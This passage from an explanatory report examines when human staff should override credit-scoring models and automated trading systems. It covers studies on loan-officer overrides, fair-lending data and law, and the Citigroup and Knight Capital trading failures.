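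Another assumption may understate what officers contributed. The researchers assumed that when the model would have refused a loan, the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. If the company had no one else to lend to, the money would have earned nothing, and the officer would deserve credit for the loan's whole profit. The company brought officers back partly to find more customers, so it may well have had money to spare.

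The estimate also assumes that each borrower would have been equally likely to default on the model's terms. When the model would have refused an applicant, the estimate therefore doesn't count any default that the refusal would have prevented. The effect is probably small, because the company recovered the principal on nearly all its loans, although about 16% were more than ten days late at some point. Its collectors visit borrowers and may contact their relatives and business associates, and China doesn't allow personal bankruptcy. A lender that loses £5,000 on each default, like the one in the earlier examples, would lose far more from the same mistakes.

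The high recovery rate could also mean that the model was refusing too many people. If so, the company could have made some of the same gains by relaxing the model's limits, without a half-hour meeting for every applicant. The profit figures don't deduct the cost of those meetings or of chasing late payers.

### When the pandemic changed the odds

People might have a clearer advantage when a model's training data no longer resemble the present. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) looked for this advantage in American car loans made before and after the Covid pandemic began.

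Comparing default rates on loans approved by software and by people would mislead, because lenders let software approve the safest applicants and send doubtful ones to people. Khoei avoided this problem by studying the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen, where the chance that software alone would approve a loan jumped at certain credit scores. At Nissan, it rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers just above and just below such a score are much alike, so a jump in defaults at the same score suggests that automation affected defaults.

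Before the pandemic, Khoei found no clear difference between the two methods near these scores. For loans made afterwards, automated approval rather than approval by a person raised the chance of default by an estimated 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 and 14.3 within 36.

These estimates are very large for a group of 179,968 loans with average default rates of 0.3%, 1.4% and 2.7% over the same periods. One reason is the method. After the pandemic began, crossing one of the scores raised the chance of automation by only about 5.6 percentage points. To find the effect of automation itself, the calculation in essence divides the extra defaults by that small number. An extra 0.2 defaults per 100 loans would become

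0.2 / 0.056 ≈ 3.6 extra defaults per 100 automated loans

A small error in the number of extra defaults is magnified just as much. The 36-month estimate is consistent with a true effect between about 2.5 and 26 percentage points. The 12-month estimate also cannot apply to automated loans in general. If every automated loan made after the pandemic began had carried an extra 3.6 points of risk, those loans alone would have pushed the whole group's default rate to about 0.7%, more than twice the actual figure.

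Khoei also compared lenders that automated all their decisions with lenders that used both methods, across about 4.5 million loans. Defaults within 12 months rose by 1.2 percentage points at the fully automated lenders relative to the others. But before the pandemic, the default rate was 0.4% at the fully automated lenders and 2.5% at the mixed ones, and Khoei's averages imply that defaults then fell sharply overall. If both rates had halved, the gap would have narrowed by about one point even if the software performed no differently. Khoei adjusts for credit scores and incomes, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

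After the pandemic began, human underwriters approved smaller loans relative to the value of the car than software did. Khoei thinks that they gave less weight to credit scores inflated by government support, and that they anticipated layoffs in the worst-hit industries. This is plausible, but the data don't include the underwriters' reasons.

The gap near the cut-off scores later narrowed, probably because lenders retrained their models on newer data. In the meantime, the mixed lenders moved only 2.6% of their loans from software to people. Khoei suggests they had too few underwriters and couldn't quickly train more. A bank that counts on human judgement in a crisis would need to keep enough experienced staff in ordinary times, when they may add little.

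At these companies, software approved or rejected the clear cases and sent the rest to a credit analyst. The results are therefore better evidence for widening the range of cases sent to analysts in a crisis than for letting staff override any decision they choose.

### How a score changes the people who use it

People may also work differently when they know a model will assess the same case. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Incentive Effect of IT*, ran a trial in eight branches of BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. In each branch, a committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists could approve a loan, reject it, ask for more information or refer it to a regional manager.

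The researchers randomly divided applications into three groups. The committee saw no credit score for one group and saw the score at the start for another. For the third, it had to reach a provisional decision, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards.

Committees approved or rejected 89% of applications themselves when they had no score. Having a score raised that share by 4.6 percentage points and cut referrals to regional managers by about half. Committees also spent about 16% longer on each application, with most of the extra time going to difficult ones. The average default rate didn't change, so committees handled more of the hard cases without an obvious loss of quality.

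In the group with provisional decisions, about 75% of the increase in decisions came before anyone saw the score, when the committees had no new information. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the prospect of a score encouraged loan officers to assess borrowers more carefully or share what they knew. The 75% is a rough estimate, since the number of decisions before and after the score appeared did not differ statistically significantly.

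The committees used a score as an aid, so the trial doesn't test whether they should overrule one. But it supports the EDPS's suggestion that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's.

A person's involvement can also affect customers. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. A model produced investment advice, which the bank's advisers could change before it was final. The advisers changed it significantly, but its average quality did not fall.

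The researchers then gave customers either the model's advice or the version the advisers had finalised. Customers followed the advisers' version more closely, especially for riskier investments, and earned more as a result. Another group received the advisers' version with no mention of AI, and followed it about as closely. In a separate online experiment, Yang and colleagues attributed the effect mainly to emotional trust in a human source, and found no evidence that people expected better advice from a person and a model working together.

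That trust helped customers because the advice was sound, but it could just as easily lead them to follow bad advice. Customers' confidence in a bank's reviewers is therefore not evidence that the reviewers make better decisions. The experiment also offers little guidance on how often an officer should reverse a loan decision, because it concerned investment advice, which customers were free to ignore.

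### How capital rules make banks measure overrides

Banks can use their own data instead of relying on other companies' experiments. Those that use their own models to calculate capital, the funds they hold against unexpected losses, must already measure some overrides. These banks rate each borrower by the chance of default. An officer who moves a borrower to a safer rating usually reduces the capital the bank needs, so supervisors want to know whether such changes are justified.

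The international standards of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision require these banks to monitor cases in which staff override a model's rating, exclude a variable or alter an input. Banks must identify who can approve an override and must track the performance of overridden cases separately. The requirement to monitor altered inputs covers the kind of hidden change that loan officers made at the European bank that barred overrides.

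Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank to document when human judgement may override the inputs or outputs of its rating process, and who may approve an override. The bank must record each override and the person responsible, and later analyse how the affected loans performed, including the results for each person who made overrides. Under EBA guidelines, a bank should also set a maximum acceptable rate of overrides for each model.

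Suppose officers at the example lender lower the predicted default risk of 1,000 borrowers from 12% to 6%, and the bank lends to all of them. The officers' estimate was right if about 60 default, and the model's was right if about 120 do. If 90 default, the officers were right that these borrowers were safer than predicted, but overestimated how much safer. The loans would then make an average profit of only £5 each.

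A bank needs longer to assess individual officers. An officer with 40 such overrides should see about two defaults if her judgement is right and about five if the model's is. Four defaults would be weak evidence either way. The bank would need several years of records, or it could group officers' decisions by the reason they gave.

These rules cover only ratings, so they miss cases where a bank overrides a decision to refuse a loan without changing the applicant's rating. They also don't apply to lenders that calculate capital in other ways, or to many lenders that aren't banks. When a lender refuses an applicant the model would have approved (a high-side override), there is no loan to track.

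In 1997 the OCC, a US bank regulator, issued guidance on credit-scoring models that covered how banks should control and monitor overrides. It rescinded that guidance in April 2026, when it replaced its wider guidance on managing models. Banks can still keep the same records, and they have good reason to if they want to know whether their officers' overrides improve lending decisions.

### When an override is likely to help

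An override is most likely to help when the officer can verify a relevant fact that the model lacks. The applicant who missed payments while in hospital fits, because a letter can confirm her account. The opaque firms in the slider experiment also fit, and the Chinese borrowers who could explain a lawsuit or an odd payment may fit too.

A case doesn't meet that test just because it is complicated. Suppose an applicant has six loans, an old bankruptcy and an irregular income, all on record. The officer has the same facts as the model and is probably worse at combining them. Evidence from both the car-loan experiment and the Chinese lender suggests this. But if the officer also learns that a seventh loan is missing from the credit file, she has a reason to step in.

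A sudden change in the economy can make loan officers better than the model at judging a whole group of borrowers. The bank should then tighten the rule for that group or have people decide those applications until it can retrain the model.

An officer who comes from the applicant's home town, or who is trying to catch up with colleagues by the end of the day, is a poor choice to overrule a model. A bank can reassign that officer's case before anyone decides it. It could also ask every officer who proposes an override to name a fact the model didn't have, rather than just disagree with the score.

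### A trial that would settle it

The example lender could test its own overrides. Officers would first record their own judgement, then see the model's result and say whether they wanted to override it. Suppose they wanted to approve 300 applicants a month whom the model would refuse.

To test the officers' judgement, a lender would need to approve the refused applicants the officers pick and a random sample of other refused applicants with similar predicted risks, then compare default rates. A profit on the officers' choices alone wouldn't prove that they had chosen well, because the model's cut-off might simply be too strict. If 7% of each group defaulted, the lender should move the cut-off and save the cost of the reviews.

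If the loans chosen by officers had a true default rate of 7% and those in the random sample 10%, the lender would need about 1,350 loans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would find enough applicants in under five months, then have to wait for the loans to be repaid or default. At a 10% default rate, it would expect to lose £50 on each loan in the random sample, or £67,500 in all.

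High-side overrides need the opposite test. The lender would approve a random half of the loans that officers wanted to refuse. If the officers were right and 15% of these borrowers defaulted, about 215 loans would usually be enough to show that such lending loses money, with an expected loss of about £70,000. The lender should exclude suspected fraud and anyone who clearly couldn't afford the repayments, since a default also harms the borrower.

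These tests would show whether officers pick the right cases while researchers are watching, but not whether a general power to override attracts favours and bribes, or whether removing it leads staff to alter the data. To test that, the lender would have to randomly assign whole branches to work with overrides, a referral band or neither, and compare their total profit after staff and debt collection costs. Branches differ a lot, so this experiment would need dozens of them and probably several lenders. Lenders in the EU have good reason to start soon, because the AI Act might not let them bar staff from intervening in credit decisions after December 2027.

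## Do overrides make lending fairer?

A lender can raise its profit through overrides and still treat one group of customers worse than another. Supporters of human review expect loan officers to notice and correct a model's unfair treatment of some applicants, while opponents expect them to bring their own prejudices into a rule that would otherwise treat everyone alike.

Models can be biased. Bowen, Price and colleagues gave several commercial language models real American mortgage applications in which they had varied the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended different approval decisions and interest rates for Black and white applicants. An officer who corrected those differences would make lending fairer. But many credit models cannot use race, and an officer who makes exceptions mainly for people like herself could make their results less fair.

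### How exceptions can create a gap

Suppose 400 of the example lender's applicants have a predicted default risk of 12%, half from group A and half from group B. The model refuses them all because its cut-off is about 9.1%. Officers then approve some of those who ask for an exception (low-side overrides). The table shows two ways group A could end up with twice as many loans as group B.

| Cause of the gap | Group | Refused by the model | Asked for an exception | Approved by an officer | Final approval rate |
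|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A asks more often | A | 200 | 80 | 40 | 20% |
| Group A asks more often | B | 200 | 40 | 20 | 10% |
| Officers favour group A | A | 200 | 60 | 40 | 20% |
| Officers favour group A | B | 200 | 60 | 20 | 10% |

In the first case, officers approve half of the requests from each group, but group A asks more often, perhaps because more of its members know someone at the bank. In the second case, officers approve two-thirds of the requests from group A and one-third of those from group B. The loans look the same in both cases, so a bank can tell the two cases apart only if it also records the requests that officers turned down.

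Equal approval rates at equal scores are a fair test only if a given score corresponds to the same default rate in both groups. If the model ignores rent payments and group B contains many reliable tenants, group B applicants with a predicted risk of 12% might default only 8% of the time, which is low enough to qualify for approval. Officers who approved more people from group B would then be correcting the model's error.

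### Overrides in American mortgage lending

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compares lenders' decisions with those of software on nearly 9 million American mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders had put each application through software from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, which buy or insure many of the country's mortgages. The software predicts default and checks whether the loan is eligible for the relevant programme. It cannot use an applicant's race, ethnicity or neighbourhood.

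The software only recommends whether to approve a loan. An underwriter at the lender checks the documents and makes the final decision, and may refuse a loan the software recommended or approve one it did not.

Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The table shows each group's additional refusals per 100 applications compared with white applicants, first overall and then among increasingly similar applicants.

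| Applications compared | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Same software recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Same recommendation, similar finances and same lender | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Similar finances and same lender, software recommended approval | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Similar finances and same lender, software did not recommend approval | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

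"Similar finances" covers credit score, income, debt payments relative to income, and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The comparison also accounts for the county and month of the application. Bhutta and colleagues also found a remaining gap of 1 to 2 percentage points in the version they published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025.

The last two rows show the two kinds of override separately. Lenders refused about 7% of the applications that the software favoured, and did so more often when the applicant was Black, Hispanic or Asian. They approved about 40% of the applications it did not favour, but did so less often for applicants from these groups.

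The gap is wider among applications the software did not recommend approving, but there are far fewer of them. The software recommended approval for about 86 of every 100 Black applicants. An extra 1.8% of those 86 is about 1.5 refusals, while an extra 3.0% of the other 14 is about 0.4. High-side overrides therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the unexplained refusals of Black applicants. A bank that checked only the overrides that approved applicants against the software's recommendation would miss most of these refusals.

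Barring overrides would have done little to close the overall gap. The software alone would have refused 14% of Black applicants and 5% of white ones, a difference of 8.5 points before rounding. Much of that difference reflects finances, since the average credit score was 685 for Black applicants and 726 for white ones. Past discrimination, for example by employers, may have helped lower Black applicants' scores. Bhutta and colleagues did not examine whether every factor that lenders consider is justified.

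### Is the remaining gap discrimination?

The remaining two points could reflect facts missing from the data, such as an applicant's savings. Bhutta and colleagues found some evidence of this in the software's recommendations. Among applicants with similar recorded finances, the software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants than for white ones. It cannot use race, so the two groups must have differed in other ways that it took into account. For Hispanic and Asian applicants this difference was close to zero, so it explains less of why lenders refused them more often.

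Bhutta and colleagues also measured how strict the 100 largest lenders were, using only their decisions on white applicants. The strictest third refused Black applicants 3.8 percentage points more often than similar white applicants, compared with 0.7 points among the least strict third. The researchers think strict lenders set higher standards for everyone, and that Black applicants more often fall short on factors missing from the data. In a comparison of 48 lenders, the stricter ones also had fewer borrowers who fell seriously behind on payments, even among loans with similar recorded finances.

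This explanation is plausible, but strict lenders also override more of the software's approvals, which gives their staff more chances to treat people differently. Their loans perform better, which suggests that their standards identify risk but doesn't show that they apply those standards equally.

Prejudice in face-to-face meetings doesn't explain the pattern well either. At online lenders that had automated more of the process, the unexplained gap for Black applicants was about 3.9 points, nearly twice the gap at other lenders.

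Some of the gap may come from paperwork. Lenders attributed many of the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. In a separate survey of people who had obtained mortgages, 21% had redone paperwork because of processing delays, and Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to have done so than similar white borrowers. An officer who helps one applicant find a missing payslip but lets another's application fail can create a gap without consciously applying different standards.

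Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the two-point gap overstates the role of unequal treatment. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s found a gap of about eight points after similar adjustments, and Bhutta and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to better compliance with fair-lending law. The small gap in 2018 and 2019 was therefore measured in a closely watched market, and officers who make unsecured loans with less scrutiny might behave differently.

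### When the model itself is biased

The mortgage data cannot show whether people correct a model that discriminates, because the software did not use race. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this directly in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources.

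The applicants were 528 members of the public. In the lending version, each received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, and invested it in a project that returned 300. They could then repay any amount they liked, and repaid 108 on average. In the hiring version, they added up numbers for five minutes.

The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

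Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group of 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from the fair AI, and 477 saw recommendations from the generic one. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. Participants' pay depended on how much a chosen borrower repaid or how many sums a chosen worker completed.

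The warning made no measurable difference, since participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation.

This weak influence still changed whom the professionals chose. When deciding alone, they tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

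The preferences participants had stated beforehand affected their choices equally in all three groups. The fair AI therefore did not reduce the influence of these preferences, and neither version of the AI increased it.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first part, but the second depends on whether overseen decisions are compared with those of professionals alone or those of the AI alone. The generic AI made professionals less fair to women than they had been without it. Yet they ignored so much of its advice that their choices were probably less biased than the AI's own would have been. Ignoring a fair model's advice would weaken its effect in the same way.

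The experiment also gave participants little chance to do what supporters of overrides want reviewers to do. They saw only the facts the model had used, and could not phone an applicant or ask for a document. They received no feedback on whether their choices were good. They were choosing between two people rather than reversing a refusal, and only a few euros were at stake.

In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said that at work they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Employees who do this are unlikely to correct a bias that their managers find profitable. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that organisations review overrides for bias and limit them to factors that only a person can judge.

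### Overriding when the reasons conflict

Another experiment, reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), suggests a narrower use for overrides. Loan evaluators worked with an algorithm that was already highly accurate, and the researchers varied whether the evaluators could see the main reasons for its recommendations.

Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons did not disagree with it much more often, but they were better at choosing when to disagree. Their disagreements were most useful when the reasons seemed to contradict one another, though too much disagreement made decisions worse.

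Suppose a model refuses an applicant and lists as its main reasons a high income, ten years with one employer and a new credit card. The first two would normally count in her favour. Noticing this gives an officer a specific reason to check the file, such as a possible error in the data, whereas simply disliking the result does not.

The evaluators rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more people who later defaulted. In the interview, Lu didn't give percentages for these gains, but he said they came from a relatively small set of cases.

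Lu calls the result fairer because a wrongful rejection harms someone who would have repaid. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it is different from treating groups equally. If evaluators corrected 50 wrongful rejections and 45 of those applicants were men, the decisions would become more accurate, but the gap between men and women would grow.

A related field experiment at a large Asian microloan company did look at gender. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators made more accurate and less gender-biased decisions when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. The professionals in the European experiment also saw explanations, but they had only six facts about each applicant. More information may have helped Lu and Zhang's evaluators replace assumptions about men and women with facts about the borrower. But the two experiments differ in many other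 ways, so comparing them cannot prove this.

### How examiners test overrides

American bank examiners have long treated overrides as a possible source of discrimination. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* says overrides can widen access to credit but could also lead to unlawful discrimination. It adds that frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's policies. Such a lender should probably change its model or cut-off, which would help every similar applicant.

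Examiners start with the lender's records. The *Examination Handbook* (2007) of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former regulator of savings banks, lists what they should request, including the number of high-side and low-side overrides of each type, any guidance to staff on when they may override, and every cut-off used during the period, with reasons for any change. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009) deal separately with unequal treatment by staff who apply a scoring system and with unequal effects of the scoring algorithm.

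With these records, an examiner can compare applicants who had similar scores. In the earlier example, officers approved 40 of 200 people from group A and 20 of 200 from group B. If both groups had the same chance of an exception, a gap that large would appear by luck less than one time in 100. If a small branch approved 8 of 40 people from group A and 4 of 40 from group B, the rates would still be 20% and 10%, but luck would produce such a gap about one time in four.

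The examiner would then need to read individual files. The OCC's fair-lending handbook covers overrides, and the OCC also has guidance on identifying marginal transactions, the cases a bank could have decided either way. An examiner might find that officers approved a man from group A with two missed payments and a hospital letter, but refused a woman from group B with the same record and a similar letter. The bank would have to explain the difference, and would struggle to do so if its officers had recorded no reasons.

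### What American law now counts as discrimination

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice falls more heavily on one group and the lender cannot justify it as a business necessity. In the earlier table, officers who favour group A are engaging in disparate treatment if the groups differ by race. Considering exceptions only for people who ask could have a disparate impact.

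The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, according to the FDIC's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2025), so it covers overrides. The regulation that implements the Act also recognised disparate impact, in wording from 1977, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that wording in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The rule states that the Act does not allow claims of disparate impact.

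Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the change, most of them opposed. Critics argue in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent legal authority. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act.

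Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (May 2026) noted that, despite the rule, claims of disparate impact remained possible under some state laws and, for home loans, under the Fair Housing Act. It said the rule would probably have the largest effects in areas such as credit cards, car finance and personal loans.

Disparate treatment remains illegal, but the CFPB has also changed how it looks for violations. The agency told Congress in spring 2026 that it was concentrating on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). An email telling officers to refuse exceptions to Black applicants would be direct evidence, but a table of unequal override rates would not, even if it was the only sign that officers were favouring one group. Banks may therefore have to look for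 such favouritism without pressure from the CFPB.

### Testing the model, the reviewer and both together

None of these studies fully settles which of the two expectations is right, because each lacks a comparison. Bhutta and colleagues could compare the software's recommendations with the decisions of lenders who had seen them, but not with those of lenders deciding alone. The European experiment compared people with and without an AI's advice, but its main results do not include what the AI would have chosen alone. The experiments with loan evaluators suggest that explanations can improve the decisions a person and an AI make together, but they don't show that those decisions treat every group equally.

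A bank could fill these gaps with test applications. It would create pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's name, which would suggest a different group in each, then put each file through three processes: the model alone, an officer who cannot see the model's result, and an officer who can. The bank would deliberately bias some of the results shown to officers against one group. With about 200 files for each group in each process, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 20% and 10%.

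If officers removed the deliberate bias and added none when the model was neutral, the test would support the idea that people correct unfair models. If they followed the bias, or created a gap where the model had none, it would support barring overrides or restricting them to a few verifiable reasons. Officers would have to be unable to recognise the test files. The test would also provide little evidence about soft information, because invented applicants could not answer phone calls.

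The bank also cannot use test files to check whether the model is right about real borrowers. For that, it would have to lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. Suppose it wants to know whether group B's applicants with a predicted risk of 12% default 12% of the time, like group A's, or only 8%. It would need to make about 880 loans to each group. At a 12% default rate, it would expect to lose £160 a loan, or about £141,000 per group. If group B's true rate was 8%, it would instead expect to make about £53,000 on that group's loans.

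Comparing defaults only among the loans that officers chose to approve would be cheaper, but Bhutta and colleagues warn that it could mislead. Suppose officers judge risk correctly and approve anyone whose risk of default is 8% or less. If all the approved applicants from group A have a risk of 8%, while half of those from group B have a risk of 2% and the other half 8%, the default rates will be 8% and 5%. Officers would seem to hold group B to a stricter standard, although they applied the same one to everyone.

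If the random sample showed that the model overstated group B's risk, the bank would have a good case for overrides, but only until it corrected the model.

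## Can people intervene fast enough to help?

A loan officer usually has hours or days to decide whether to override a model. But trading software can send thousands of orders while someone reads a warning, and an instant payment arrives within seconds. A person may therefore make the right decision too late. Regulators have reconstructed two trading failures in enough detail to show how the time was spent.

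### A $444 billion typing error

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in London, a trader at Citigroup's British broker wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The order form had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

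The trader then looked at a field that should have shown the basket's value. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the price feed behind that field was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

Next, the software compared the order with two kinds of limit. A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block produces a warning that the trader can dismiss. Citigroup's system listed both kinds in one box, which contained 711 warnings but showed only 18 without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them were hard blocks. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list.

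The table shows what each control stopped. The values are rounded, so they don't add up exactly.

| Control | Orders stopped | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on the size of each order | 58 | $248bn |
| Soft blocks | 0 | $0 |
| Rejection by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic suspension after trading had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| None of these | 42 left running | $24.6bn |

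The trading algorithm split the orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day and had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the basket. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the broker £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

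### Why the hard blocks worked and the warnings did not

The soft blocks left the decision to the trader who had just made the mistake. The intended basket was too small to trigger any of the warnings about value, so even one should have surprised the trader. But a trader who sees hundreds of warnings in a box may assume that the software is too sensitive. One soft block should have warned that the whole basket exceeded $100 million, but because of the missing price data, it showed only that the total could not be found.

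Shorter warnings might not have been enough, because after dismissing the list, the trader saw a final confirmation box with a total of about $196 billion and clicked "OK". A bank could instead make the trader type the total again. It could also require a colleague to approve any basket above a certain size, since the colleague would be less likely to misread the total as the number they expected.

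The automatic suspensions worked better than the soft blocks because they did not depend on anyone paying attention. A careless click can let an order through a soft block, but a suspended order stays on hold until an employee releases it. The monitoring teams missed or ignored most of the alerts that morning, yet $163 billion of orders remained on hold.

Hard blocks work only if someone sets them sensibly. Citigroup's limit for a single order was $2 billion, and its London desk had no hard limit for a whole basket. Its New York desk had introduced a hard basket limit in 2013, and it was $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have cancelled the entire basket. Another control suspended trading in any share whose price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% at the start of the pandemic and never reviewed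 it.

Within two weeks the bank introduced a $4 billion basket limit in London, cut the limit for a single order to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. The basket limit still allows large mistakes. A trader who meant to sell $58 million could sell 60 times as much, about $3.5 billion, without reaching it. A hard limit has to be above the largest trade the desk might legitimately make, so the bank also needs warnings that people take seriously for orders below the limit.

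### Where the fourteen minutes went

The algorithm began sending orders at 08:56:40 and within six seconds had generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave and had handed over eight minutes earlier to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. As share prices fell, the staff there telephoned other trading desks and searched news services for the cause, but did not connect the fall with their own bank.

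A separate team was supposed to look for signs of a disorderly market, but according to the PRA, its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later because nobody had replied.

The trader found the mistake without help from either team. At 09:07 a risk screen showed a fast-growing $800 million short position, which gains when prices fall. The trader had expected a long position of about $1.1 billion, which gains when prices rise. It took several attempts to cancel the basket, and the last orders stopped at 09:10:30.

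People took about ten minutes to notice the problem and another three and a half to stop it. An instant stop button would have saved only the last quarter of that time. At the average pace of about $100 million a minute, it would have prevented roughly $350 million of the $1.4 billion in sales. Human intervention eventually helped, mainly because the algorithm was selling slowly and had sold less than 1% of the orders it received in almost 14 minutes.

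### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, had much less time to intervene. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its order-routing software cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or around $10 million a minute. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

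The fault had been in Knight's code for years. Knight's router took a customer's order, split it into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg did this too, and counted the shares it had bought or sold so it would stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

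In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. The technician who installed it missed one of the router's eight servers, and Knight's procedures did not require anyone to check the work.

When the programme opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares and $3.15 billion of short positions.

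Staff had a chance to prevent all this. From about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, senior staff could see a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced that limit. The monitoring tool did not display it, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Like the risk gauge at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, the tool did not control the trades. If Knight had linked the limit to the router, the software could have stopped almost immediately, because at that morning's average pace the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

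Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. One of their attempted repairs was to go back to the previous version, a natural response to a fault on launch day. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old code on every server, so more customer orders set off Power Peg.

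The repair went wrong because staff misunderstood the fault, which is likely to happen again under time pressure. But they did not need to understand the fault to disconnect the router. A bank should therefore separate the decision to stop from the search for a cause, and test in advance whether its previous software version can safely handle current orders.

### What the rules require

The SEC had already adopted the main American rule, its market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. It requires automatic controls that block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch orders that are the wrong size or price, or that look like duplicates. The chief executive must certify each year that the firm complies.

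Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule, but had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that problem but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. It paid $12 million to settle the later case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

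EU law goes further on stopping automated trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every market they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, so that they can cancel one group of orders without cancelling the rest.

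ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may use a mixture of switches and procedures, as long as one decision can withdraw all its orders at once. A firm with ten trading systems can therefore have a switch for each, but it should not need ten managers to agree to use them.

Several of the regulation's other requirements address failures like those at Knight and Citigroup:

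- Software must prevent orders of unusually large value or volume from reaching the market, and block orders whose price is outside set bounds.
- A system must switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on. This would probably have halted Power Peg early.
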